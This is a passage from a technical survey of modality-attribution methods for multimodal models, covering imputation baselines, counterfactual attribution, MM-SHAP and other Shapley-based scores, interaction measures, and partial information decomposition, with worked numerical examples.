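| How the system handles missing data | Phantom share, average patient as reference | Phantom share, background sample as reference |
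|---|---|---|
| Fills in the average | 0% | 17.8% |
| Fills in values predicted from the other data | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Fills in the average and adds a "missing" flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Uses a learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Deletes the modality's token | 19.0% | 13.1% |

Filling in the average for a missing modality looks perfect when the attribution method also uses the average as its reference, and second worst under the other reference. The 0% in the first case follows from the arithmetic, because a missing PET scan filled in with the average equals the reference, so the difference is zero whatever the model does.

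The background sample gives a different result because a model's output for the average patient can differ from its average output over all patients. Suppose half of all patients have an amyloid level of 0 and half have 100, and the model adds 40 percentage points to the risk when the level is above 60. A patient with no PET scan is assigned the average level of 50, so the model adds nothing. It adds 20 points on average for random patients, so compared with them, the missing scan appears to have lowered this patient's risk by 20 points.

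With all four modalities hidden, the phantom share against the background sample ranged from 28% to 45%. This was hard to detect from the models' predictions, because all five approaches ranked patients by risk about equally well.

Kamalov argues that a faithful explanation should give no credit to a test that nobody performed. This is right for an explanation that a doctor will read as medical evidence. But the credit can still describe the model accurately, because replacing the filled-in value with the reference changes the output. When the system predicts the PET result from a patient's memory tests, some of the credit for "PET" reflects information from those tests. A report could label such credit as coming from an estimated value instead of a scan.

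### Generating a similar patient

Hasić and colleagues propose Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which searches for a similar image and report that would lead the classifier to a different prediction. It uses these as the stand-ins, instead of blank inputs or data from random patients.

Two diffusion models, one for images and one for text, generate the edits. The image model adds noise to the original X-ray and then removes it, which produces a slightly different but plausible X-ray. It can restrict the changes to one region. The text model replaces or deletes sentences, drawing on sentences from the training data. CMA keeps many candidates and favours those that lower the probability of the original prediction. It needs only the classifier's scores for each class, so it also works on models whose internals are inaccessible.

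A candidate counts as a counterfactual only if the classifier predicts a different class for it. CMA then adds noise to the edited image and reconstructs it several times, and the classifier must still predict the new class every time. This helps exclude edits that change the prediction only because of a fragile pattern of pixels. From the candidates that pass, CMA keeps a few that are close to the original. If none passes, it keeps the one with the lowest score for the original prediction and flags the search as unsuccessful.

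CMA next combines the original and edited inputs in all four possible ways. These are its coalitions, the sets of modalities that keep their original content. For each one, it computes the log-odds of the original prediction, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. Here is an example with invented numbers for a patient whose predicted diagnosis is a collapsed lung:

| Image | Report | Probability of collapsed lung | Log-odds |
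|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Original | Edited | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Edited | Original | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Edited | Edited | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Restoring the original image in the edited pair raises the log-odds by 4.4, and restoring only the original report raises them by 0.8. Restoring both raises them by 5.1, slightly less than the sum, and CMA reports the difference separately, as an interaction between image and text. If CMA keeps several counterfactuals, it averages the scores over them.

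A doctor can also inspect the edits. Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays in which a hospital marker served as a shortcut for "abnormal". For one X-ray, removing the marker changed the prediction to "normal", while editing only the report left it at "abnormal". CMA can also compare the modality contributions for a patient with those of a reference group and flag unusual ones for review.

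The result still depends on which counterfactual the search finds. CMA can edit one modality or both. If it changes only the image, the report is the same in all four combinations, so the text gets a contribution of zero and the image gets 100%. If the search had found an equally good edit to the report alone, the text would have got 100%. Averaging over several counterfactuals helps only if the search finds both image-only and text-only edits. CMA uses the classifier's scores to propose and select text edits, but only to select image edits. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can affect which counterfactuals it finds.

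The diffusion models also limit CMA because they can produce only changes that resemble their training data, and an edit that changes the prediction may not make medical sense. CMA still includes mismatched pairs, since two of the four combinations pair an original input with an edited one. Small edits should make these mismatches milder than those from random swaps. Generating the counterfactuals takes 45–71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, or about 12 to 20 hours for 1,000 patients. Hasić and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to checking a model offline than to explaining each prediction as it is made.

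## Shapley values summed over the tokens of each modality

Replacing a whole image can miss evidence that a model took from one part of it, as with the photograph of a dog captioned "a cat". Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, MM-SHAP, scores each token (a word or image patch) separately, then adds up the scores for each modality. The scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. Here the players are the tokens, and the winnings are the model's output.

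### The Shapley value

Let v(S) be the model's output when it receives only the tokens in coalition S, with stand-ins for the rest. The Shapley value of token j, in an input of p tokens, is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is the change in output when j joins S. The first is the fraction of all p! orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that j makes when the tokens join one at a time, over all possible orders.

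Suppose the pneumonia model receives one image patch, which shows a cloudy area in the lung, and the two-word note "no fever".

| Tokens shown | Logit for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "no" | 0 |
| "fever" | 2 |
| "no", "fever" | −1 |
| Patch | 4 |
| Patch, "no" | 4 |
| Patch, "fever" | 6 |
| Patch, "no", "fever" | 3 |

Adding "fever" raises the logit by 2 if "no" is still hidden and lowers it by 1 if "no" is already there. The weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single token and 1/3 for the pair, so

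φ(fever) = 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−1) = 0.5.

The same calculation gives −1.5 for "no" and 4 for the patch.

Shapley values have four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output with all tokens minus the output with none. Here, 4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 3.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a token that never changes the output gets zero.
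- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two models' outputs, each token's value is the sum of its values for the two models.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) restates. However, the rule only divides up the numbers v(S), which depend on the stand-ins. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of filling in the missing inputs. This choice also determines whether the null player property guarantees that an input the model ignores gets no credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that it does for marginal stand-ins but not for conditional ones.

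### MM-SHAP step by step

For an image and a caption, MM-SHAP works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches, using more and smaller patches for longer captions, so that both modalities have similar numbers of tokens. Most examples get 16 patches.
2. Draw 2p + 1 random coalitions from all p tokens, mixing words and patches.
3. For each coalition, replace the hidden words with a mask token, turn the hidden patches black and record the model's output, such as the probability that the image and the caption match.
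4. Estimate every token's Shapley value from these outputs.
5. Add up the absolute values for the text tokens, Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ|, and do the same for the patches to get Φ_I.
6. Divide by the total: T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I) and V-SHAP = Φ_I / (Φ_T + Φ_I).

In the pneumonia example, Φ_T is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and Φ_I is 4, so T-SHAP is 33%. Parcalabescu and Frank take absolute values because they want to know whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the prediction. One consequence is that the modality totals no longer satisfy efficiency, since they add up to 6 while the logit rose by only 3. (The formula printed in their paper leaves out a division by the number of tokens, but this cancels in the shares.)

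The correct answer appears nowhere in the calculation, so MM-SHAP also works for wrong predictions.

### Results on early models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models from 2019–2021: LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, each fine-tuned for a different purpose. They used four tasks: two sets of questions about images (VQAv2 and GQA), matching images with captions, and VALSE, a benchmark that changes a phrase in a correct caption to make it wrong. The table shows T-SHAP for VALSE's correct captions and for photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned images.

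| Model | VALSE, correct caption | MSCOCO, correct caption | MSCOCO, random caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| ALBEF, tuned for image search on MSCOCO | 60.9% | 63.4% | 54.3% |
| ALBEF, tuned for image search on Flickr30k | 60.6% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| ALBEF, tuned to locate described objects | 56.0% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| ALBEF, tuned to answer questions | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.8% |

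With correct captions, CLIP was balanced, LXMERT leaned towards images and ALBEF leaned towards text. Each of the two conflicting studies of 2021 had found that all its models favoured a single modality, so these mixed results were evidence that models can collapse towards either images or text.

The last column shows that LXMERT relied more on text than on the image when the caption came from another photograph, so calling it a "visual" model is right only for some inputs. It still relied more on the image for VALSE's wrong captions, which differ from the correct ones by only a phrase.

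T-SHAP had almost no correlation with accuracy on VALSE. LXMERT ranked the right caption above the wrong one in 69% of cases on counting questions about small numbers, but in only 43% on questions designed to defeat a preference for small numbers. Its T-SHAP was 46–47% on both. MM-SHAP also produced a score for the version of ALBEF tuned to answer questions, even though that model rejected every correct caption in VALSE.

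Parcalabescu and Frank count this as an advantage, but a share doesn't measure how far the output moved. T-SHAP is 60% whether the totals for the words and patches are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.0006 and 0.0004. A report of T-SHAP should therefore also include the totals, Φ_T and Φ_I.

### Models that generate text

A chatbot's answer usually has more than one token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, therefore compute one Shapley value for every pair of an input token j and an output token t. They divide each value by the sum of absolute values for the same output token,

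rⱼₜ = φⱼₜ / Σᵢ |φᵢₜ|,

average rⱼₜ over the output tokens, and then compute T-SHAP as before. The division is necessary because the model's probabilities vary from one output token to the next, and so do the sizes of the Shapley values. It also means that every output token counts equally, including words that hardly depend on the input. Parcalabescu and Frank say that they can't certify averaging as better than the alternatives. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) adds up absolute values over all output tokens instead, and *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) computes the same grid of values for speech recognition from sound and video.

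Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with 7 billion parameters each on 100 examples per dataset. They measured T-SHAP for the answer, an explanation the model gave afterwards, and reasoning it wrote before answering.

| Model | VQAv2, answer | VALSE, answer | VALSE, explanation afterwards | VALSE, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 88% | 71% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 96% | 85% | 75% |
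| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 87% | 85% | 84% |

They conclude that these models are heavily text-centred, unlike the earlier ones. Shortcuts in the questions explain little of this. On a version of GQA with fewer such shortcuts, T-SHAP was only 0–4 points lower than on the original. (The paper's text describes a rise, but its results table shows this small fall.)

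The comparison with earlier models is uneven, though, because the newer models' text included instructions, such as a request to choose between options A and B, as well as captions. If the instructions are hidden, a model may no longer produce "A" or "B" at all, so some of the text's share probably comes from telling the model what to do. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the instructions visible in every coalition. Only the question's words and the image regions are players, and the score uses only the probabilities of the permitted answers.

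The models use the image more when explaining an answer than when giving it, which Parcalabescu and Frank see as an inconsistency. The difference could also arise because explanations describe the scene. A word such as "horse" depends on the picture in a way that the answer letter "A" may not.

### Exact values and estimates

Exact Shapley values for p tokens require the model's output for all 2ᵖ coalitions. A typical MSCOCO caption and its image have about 40 tokens to mask, so exact values would take about 1.1 trillion runs of the model. MM-SHAP approximates them with 81 runs. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

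Exact values are cheap if the players are whole modalities, because two modalities need only four runs and three need eight. *Lluna* computes them this way and keeps the sign, so a modality can score below zero, as subtitles did on average in one of its tasks. With two modalities, and v set to zero when both are missing, the formula reduces to

φ(text) = ½ [ v(text) + v(both) − v(image) ].

The shares can differ from MM-SHAP's even without sampling. In the pneumonia example, the note as a whole gets −1 and the patch gets 4, so the text's share of the absolute total is 20% instead of 33%.

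When the players are tokens, the estimate depends on which coalitions the method samples. Suppose we used a single random order in the pneumonia example. If "no" comes before "fever", "no" gets 0 and "fever" gets −1, so T-SHAP is 1/5, or 20%. If "fever" comes first, it gets 2 and "no" gets −3, so T-SHAP is 5/9, or 56%, and text becomes the dominant modality.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such errors average out over a dataset. They do for the Shapley values themselves, but not entirely for shares computed from absolute values, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel once the signs are removed. The two orders are equally likely, so the average share over many patients like this one would be 38% rather than the correct 33%.

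Using more coalitions per example reduces the error, and Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many for the individual examples they show. Pairing each order in which the tokens are added with its reverse also helps, and in this example it gives the exact values. The 2p + 1 runs are about enough to add the tokens one at a time in two orders.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured how much a larger sample of coalitions matters. They used KernelSHAP, which fits the equation v(S) ≈ v(none) + Σ φⱼ, summed over the tokens in S, to the sampled coalitions by weighted least squares. The fit weights very small and very large coalitions most heavily, and it would produce the exact Shapley values if it used every coalition. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they then combined the values into one score per example that measures how strongly the question pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the image.

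| Estimate | Model runs | Seconds per example | Correlation with the 1,500-run score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,500 | 23.4 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 850 | 13.4 | 0.999 |
| KernelSHAP | 200 | 3.3 | 0.994–0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.989–0.991 |

Seq2SHAP is a small network trained to predict Shapley values from Qwen's internal state. Its training used KernelSHAP estimates from 512 coalitions per example, so predicting the values takes little compute only once that training is done.

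These correlations are reassuring for scores that summarise a whole example, but they don't show that MM-SHAP's smaller samples are adequate. Examples in one of the two test sets had about 25 players each, so even 200 runs gave eight per player, whereas MM-SHAP uses about two per token. Values for single tokens are also less reliable than the summary scores. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that had nearly the same effect on every coalition tested. By symmetry, the two tokens in a pair should get nearly equal values. With 1,500 runs, the two estimates still differed by 0.41 standard deviations of the values in that example, although some of this difference comes from noise in the test.

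Computing time limits how much researchers can test. On older hardware, MM-SHAP took 2 seconds per image-caption pair for ALBEF and 15 seconds for LXMERT. For the LLaVA-NeXT models, comparing the Shapley values of an answer with those of its explanation took about 25 minutes per example, or roughly 42 hours for 100 examples.

### Inputs the model never saw

At most one of MM-SHAP's 81 runs uses the intact example. The others combine captions missing words with photographs containing black squares, so almost every run has the problem of unfamiliar stand-ins. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Replacing the third input alone creates combinations that can't occur, yet the model's output for them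 still affects the explanation. They also describe an attack in which a model discriminates illegally on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs, so the explanation looks fair.

Conditional stand-ins would avoid such combinations but can give credit to inputs the model ignores, so Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* recounts that the creators of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, first defined it with conditional averages and later preferred marginal ones. The causal argument for marginal averages is that they show what happens when someone sets an input to a given value, regardless of which other inputs usually accompany it. They therefore seem right for finding out what a model computes, but the model may still compute something different for masked inputs than for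 real ones.

Blocking attention to the hidden tokens can reduce that risk. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues removed all the image tokens from Qwen3-VL-4B's input in six ways and compared each output with the output of a run without an image. Attention blocking came closest, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.37, compared with 2.72 for black patches and 3.27 for grey ones. The other five methods ranked examples by their score for reliance on the text-only answer much as attention blocking did, with rank correlations of at least 0.947. But the average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 across methods, so the score is safer to use for comparing examples than as an absolute measure.

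### Answers to a different question

The other main objection is that the four properties don't guarantee that Shapley values give users the information they want. In the pneumonia example, "fever" has a value of +0.5, which a doctor would probably read as evidence for pneumonia. But hiding "fever" in the full input would raise the logit from 3 to 4. The value is positive because of coalitions in which "no" is hidden, which don't resemble any patient's actual notes.

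Kumar and colleagues make the same point about advice. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so x gets a Shapley value of +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, even though the positive value seems to suggest that a higher x would raise it.

They also question additivity, without which the Shapley value would not be the only possible rule. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. This equal split makes sense for measuring the effect of a missing input, because replacing either input with its average makes the output zero. But it is misleading for measuring how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, because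 adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by 1%.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input that matters can get a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a simple example that carries over to two modalities. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever the X-ray is abnormal. If the X-ray is normal, the model outputs 1.5 when the notes mention symptoms and −0.5 when they don't. The four combinations are equally common, and this patient has an abnormal X-ray and notes that mention symptoms.

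| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| X-ray | 1 |
| Notes | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding the X-ray raises the average output by 0.25 if the notes are unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if they are known, so the X-ray's Shapley value is zero, while the notes get 0.25. But the X-ray guarantees an output of 1 whatever the notes contain. MM-SHAP would not detect the X-ray's role either, because it takes absolute values only after averaging over coalitions.

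Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function v, not Shapley's rule. They set v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and to 0 otherwise. The X-ray then gets a value of 1 and the notes get 0. This works well for someone who wants to know what guarantees the output, but the X-ray's usual value of 0 still correctly measures how much it shifts the expected output, averaged over the two orders. For complex models, checking a guarantee against every possible input is impractical, so Létoffé and colleagues check it only against a sample.

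Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also choose v to fit their question, which is whether a token pulls the model towards its text-only answer. They define

v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_none) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p_text contains the answer probabilities without the image, p_none those with all players hidden, and p_S those for coalition S. A positive Shapley value means a pull towards the text-only answer. They criticise MM-SHAP for discarding this direction.

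They tested nine models on images that contradict common sense. In 83.5% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher score for reliance on the text-only answer. The choice of images partly explains this result, since the text-only answer is usually wrong for them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was only 63–64% on two benchmarks of ordinary photographs.

Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Treating the image and the notes as two whole inputs, with a stated replacement for whichever is removed, comes close to such a setting, because the image's Shapley value is then the average of its effect with the notes present and its effect without them. A hospital could report both effects, and a doctor would see if they had opposite signs.

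## Sharing credit when modalities overlap or work only together

When an image and the notes are redundant or synergistic, the image's effect on the prediction depends on whether the model also has the notes. Redundant modalities carry the same useful information, like an X-ray that shows pneumonia and a report that includes the diagnosis. Synergistic modalities are informative only together, like a photograph and the question "What colour is the car?"

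### Two games and three rules

Let v be the model's logit for its answer when a stand-in replaces each missing modality. In a redundant game, either modality alone raises the logit to 2. In a synergistic game, the logit stays at 0 until both modalities are present.

| Game | v(none) | v(image) | v(text) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

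The image's contribution is v(both) − v(text) when measured by removing it from the full input, and v(image) − v(none) when measured by adding it to an empty input. Its Shapley value is the average of the two.

| Rule | Image and text, redundant game | Image and text, synergistic game |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Addition | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

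In the redundant game, removal gives neither input any credit, although together they raised the logit by 2. A hospital that dropped both inputs because of this result would lose the whole effect. In the synergistic game, removal gives the inputs a total credit of 4, although they raised the logit by only 2. Shapley values always add up to the rise, but they are the same in both games, so a doctor can't use them to determine whether the answer would stay the same without one of the inputs.

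### Why the order stays the same with two modalities

The three rules disagree about the amounts, but not about which modality gets more. Under removal, the image's credit minus the text's is

[v(both) − v(text)] − [v(both) − v(image)] = v(image) − v(text).

Under addition, it is

[v(image) − v(none)] − [v(text) − v(none)] = v(image) − v(text).

The Shapley value averages the two rules, so it gives the same difference in credit between the modalities. In the earlier pneumonia example, the X-ray's share ranged from 57% to 100% depending on the rule, but its credit was always 1 more than the notes' credit.

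So if two studies of the same two-modality model use the same v and keep the signs, the choice between these rules can't make them name different dominant modalities. When studies do disagree, the cause must be something else, such as the stand-in or the quantity scored.

Taking absolute values removes this guarantee. Suppose the logit is 0 with neither input, 1 with the X-ray alone, −3 with the notes alone and 0 with both. Addition gives +1 to the X-ray and −3 to the notes, while removal gives +3 and −1. The X-ray scores 4 higher than the notes both times, but ranking by absolute value puts the notes first under addition and the X-ray first under removal.

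### A third modality can reverse the order

A hypothetical model judges a speaker's mood from a sound recording, a transcript and a video of the face. Either the recording or the transcript raises the score by 3, but they are redundant, so having both adds nothing more. The video adds 1 whichever other inputs are present.

| Rule | Recording | Transcript | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
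| Addition | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The face ranks first under removal and last under addition. It also has the lowest Shapley value here, but only because it adds so little. If it added 2 instead of 1, its Shapley value would be 2 and it would rank first, even though the recording alone would still raise the score more than the face alone.

The proof for two modalities does not extend to three, because the rules then compare different coalitions. The gap between recording and face is v(recording) − v(face) under addition, but v(recording, transcript) − v(face, transcript) under removal. The Shapley gap is the average of those two numbers, so when they have opposite signs, it takes the sign of the one with the larger absolute value.

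The ranking also depends on what counts as a modality. If we treat the recording and transcript as a single player, "speech", all three rules give speech 3 and the face 1. Merging them seems better when software made the transcript from the recording, since both then come from one source.

### Reporting the interaction separately

Some methods avoid the problem of dividing joint effects by reporting them as a separate number. Hasić and colleagues use the Shapley–Taylor index in their counterfactual method. For two modalities, it has three terms:

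- Φ(image) = v(image) − v(none)
- Φ(text) = v(text) − v(none)
- Φ(interaction) = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

They add up to v(both) − v(none). The interaction is −2 in the redundant game and +2 in the synergistic one, so it distinguishes the two games, which the Shapley value can't do. The three rules differ in how much of the interaction they give the image on top of Φ(image). Addition gives it none, Shapley gives it half and removal gives it all.

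SHAPE, by Hu and colleagues, applies the same arithmetic to accuracy. Its contribution score is a modality's Shapley value divided by the model's accuracy, and its cooperation score is the interaction. SHAPE replaces a single missing modality with zeros. If both are missing, it uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, because a model's output for an all-zero input can depend on chance factors in training.

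Hu and colleagues trained small transformers on three datasets: tweets with images (B-T4SA), speech with transcripts (CMU-MOSEI), and pairs of sentences (SNLI). In SNLI, the model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and they treat the two sentences as separate modalities. The scores below are percentages of each model's accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Contributions | Cooperation |
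|---|---|---|---|
| B-T4SA, early fusion | 95.0% | Image 0.5, text 64.4 | 1.0 |
| CMU-MOSEI, early fusion | 80.2% | Audio 0.0, text 11.5 | 0.0 |
| SNLI, early fusion | 82.5% | Premise 21.3, hypothesis 38.3 | 42.5 |
| SNLI, late fusion | 69.8% | Premise 6.4, hypothesis 45.8 | 10.6 |

The models use cross-modal cooperation only where the task requires it. Late fusion limits this cooperation on SNLI and lowers accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that such tasks need earlier fusion. Text contributes little on CMU-MOSEI because always guessing "positive" is right 71% of the time.

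The premise's contribution in the early-fusion model is half of the cooperation score, which means the premise alone gained practically nothing over guessing. Measuring its contribution by addition would therefore give about 0, while measuring it by removal would give about 43.

Hu and colleagues' results contradict their statement that the perceptual score, which uses removal, coincides with the Shapley contribution when there are only two modalities. For the same early-fusion model, the perceptual scores are 42.9 for the premise and 59.8 for the hypothesis, roughly 21 points above the Shapley-based ones. The gap between the two sentences is 17 points under both measures, as expected from the derivation. In the other three SNLI models, the gaps differ by 3–6 points between the two measures, probably because the perceptual score uses randomly swapped sentences instead of zeros.

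The interaction on CMU-MOSEI is close to zero because the models barely used the audio. One might expect it to be negative, since the transcripts come from the audio, but redundancy in the data doesn't determine the interaction in the model. Three toy models show this. Each receives an image and a report that both contain the number 2, and zero replaces any input that is removed.

| Model | Image only | Report only | Both | Interaction |
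|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the larger number | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Averages the numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies the report | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

### Interaction as a percentage

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, turn the interaction into a percentage with a method called InterSHAP. It works on the model's outputs, so it needs no correct answers. With two modalities, it reduces to

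InterSHAP = |Φ(interaction)| / (|Φ(image)| + |Φ(text)| + |Φ(interaction)|).

InterSHAP's dataset-wide score averages each term over the examples before taking its absolute value, so effects with opposite signs cancel. InterSHAP can also score single examples. With three or more modalities, it measures interactions between pairs, and Wenderoth and colleagues warn that this may miss more complex ones.

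The synergistic game scores 100% and the redundant game 33%. But a game in which each modality alone gives 2 and both together give 6 also scores 33%, because taking the absolute value removes the sign that shows whether the modalities overlap or reinforce each other. Hasić and colleagues therefore keep the signed terms alongside their percentages.

Wenderoth and colleagues used InterSHAP on networks that identify blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements. On average, interactions made up 1.9% of the model's behaviour with early fusion and 0.4% with late fusion. They contributed much more when the early-fusion model identified precursors of B cells, an immune cell type. These precursors made up only 97 of the 7,132 cells. For cells the model assigned to this class, the average probability rose from 0.007 to 0.529, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of that rise.

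On intensive-care records, InterSHAP gave 11–12% for predicting deaths and 1–7% for predicting a group of diagnoses.

### What remains when the interaction is gone

EMAP, which Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee introduced in 2020, tests how well a model performs without its interactions. The name stands for "empirical multimodally-additive function projection". It replaces the model's output M(x₁, x₂) with a sum of separate effects. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, give the formula as

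A(x₁, x₂) = E₁M + E₂M − E₁₂M.

E₁M is the average output when x₂ stays fixed and x₁ comes from each example in the dataset in turn. E₂M is the same average with the roles reversed, and E₁₂M is the average over all pairings of x₁ and x₂. The interaction is M − A, which equals the Shapley–Taylor interaction if the stand-ins are drawn from the whole dataset.

All three averages are 0.5 for the model that checks whether two coin flips differ, so A is 0.5 for every input and accuracy falls to chance. A equals M for the model that averages two numbers, so accuracy does not change.

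EMAP compares A's accuracy with the full model's. A dataset of 1,000 examples requires a million pairings, and most of these are mismatched, so the model is again run on kinds of input that were absent from its training data.

Wenderoth and colleagues also ran EMAP on their cell models. Removing the interactions did not change the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases. This is consistent with the InterSHAP result for B-cell precursors, since a rare class has little effect on overall performance, and an interaction can raise a probability without changing the predicted class.

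Lyu and colleagues use the same split to explain single predictions. When LXMERT answered "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?", an ordinary heatmap highlighted both the table and a glass bottle. The part based on the image alone highlighted a bottle, a wine glass and the table, while the interaction part highlighted only the table. This is good evidence that the model connected the question with the right object.

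In these methods, the interaction between inputs depends on which quantity is scored. Suppose a model's log-odds for pneumonia are 0 with neither input, 3 with either one alone and 6 with both. The interaction in log-odds is zero. But the corresponding probabilities are 50%, 95%, 95% and 99.8%, which give an interaction of −41 percentage points. The inputs look redundant on that scale only because a probability can't exceed 100%.

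### Partial information decomposition

An interaction of zero can mean that there is no redundancy or synergy, or that the two cancel. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, tries to measure them separately. It divides the mutual information between two inputs and an output Y into four parts:

I(image, text; Y) = R + U(image) + U(text) + S.

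R is redundant information, which either input provides. U is unique information, which only one provides, and S is synergistic information, which requires both. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives two further identities:

- I(image; Y) = R + U(image)
- I(image; Y | text) = U(image) + S

When v is the amount of information about Y, adding the image to an empty input credits it with its unique information, U(image), plus the redundancy R, which is the information that the text also provides. Removing the image from the full input credits it with U(image) plus the synergy S, which is the information available only from both modalities together. The difference between the image's contribution and the text's is U(image) − U(text) under both rules, and the interaction is S − R.

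Suppose a model flags a patient only if the X-ray and the notes are both abnormal, and each is independently abnormal half the time. The two inputs together carry 0.81 bits about the output, and each alone carries 0.31. The interaction is 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits. This is the amount by which synergy (S) exceeds redundancy (R), but we can't work out S or R from it alone.

Mutual information alone can't determine all four unknowns, because it gives only three equations. Most studies of multimodal models add a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues (2014). It is based on all possible datasets in which each input relates to the output as it does in the real data, but the inputs may relate to each other differently. The smallest amount of information that the inputs jointly provide about the output in any of these datasets is the amount that doesn't require synergy. S is the amount they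 jointly provide in the real data minus this minimum.

In the example, the X-ray and the notes each relate to the output in the same way, so in one possible dataset they are always identical. In that dataset, the notes add nothing to the X-ray, and the two together provide 0.31 bits of information about the output. Synergy S is therefore 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits, redundancy R is 0.31 bits, and both unique terms are zero.

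### From four components to one share

Amit and colleagues turn PID into a modality share. They take a model's internal vectors for the text, the image and the output, sort each kind into clusters, and estimate the four components from how often the clusters occur together. A modality's contribution is then its fraction of the unique information,

C(image) = U(image) / [U(image) + U(text)].

Amit and colleagues tested four models on five benchmarks in the 2025 version of their study and found text shares between 49% and 65%. In the 2026 conference version, they extended the analysis to six vision-language models and six benchmarks, and attributed a persistent imbalance between the modalities to low synergy.

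The score ignores redundancy and synergy, which is a serious weakness. In both games at the start of this section, neither modality has any unique information, so C is 0 divided by 0. The same problem affects one of the tests meant to validate the score. Amit and colleagues generated outputs as X₁ + X₂ from two independent inputs with the same distribution, and each input scored about 50%, as they expected. But under the definition they use, both inputs have exactly zero unique information, because each relates to the output in the same way. The 50:50 result is therefore a ratio of two numbers that are nonzero only because of clustering and estimation error.

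The score also differs sharply from MM-SHAP. On VQAv2, Amit and colleagues attribute 59% of the contribution to text for LLaVA-1.5, while MM-SHAP attributed 89–97% to text for two LLaVA-NeXT models. The models are related but not identical, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the scoring methods.

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) reports all four components for 26 models on four benchmarks. Redundancy and unique visual information were consistently small, and most of the information was either synergistic or unique to the text. Amit and colleagues' formula would give text nearly all the credit in such a model, even if the model relied mainly on combining the question with the image.

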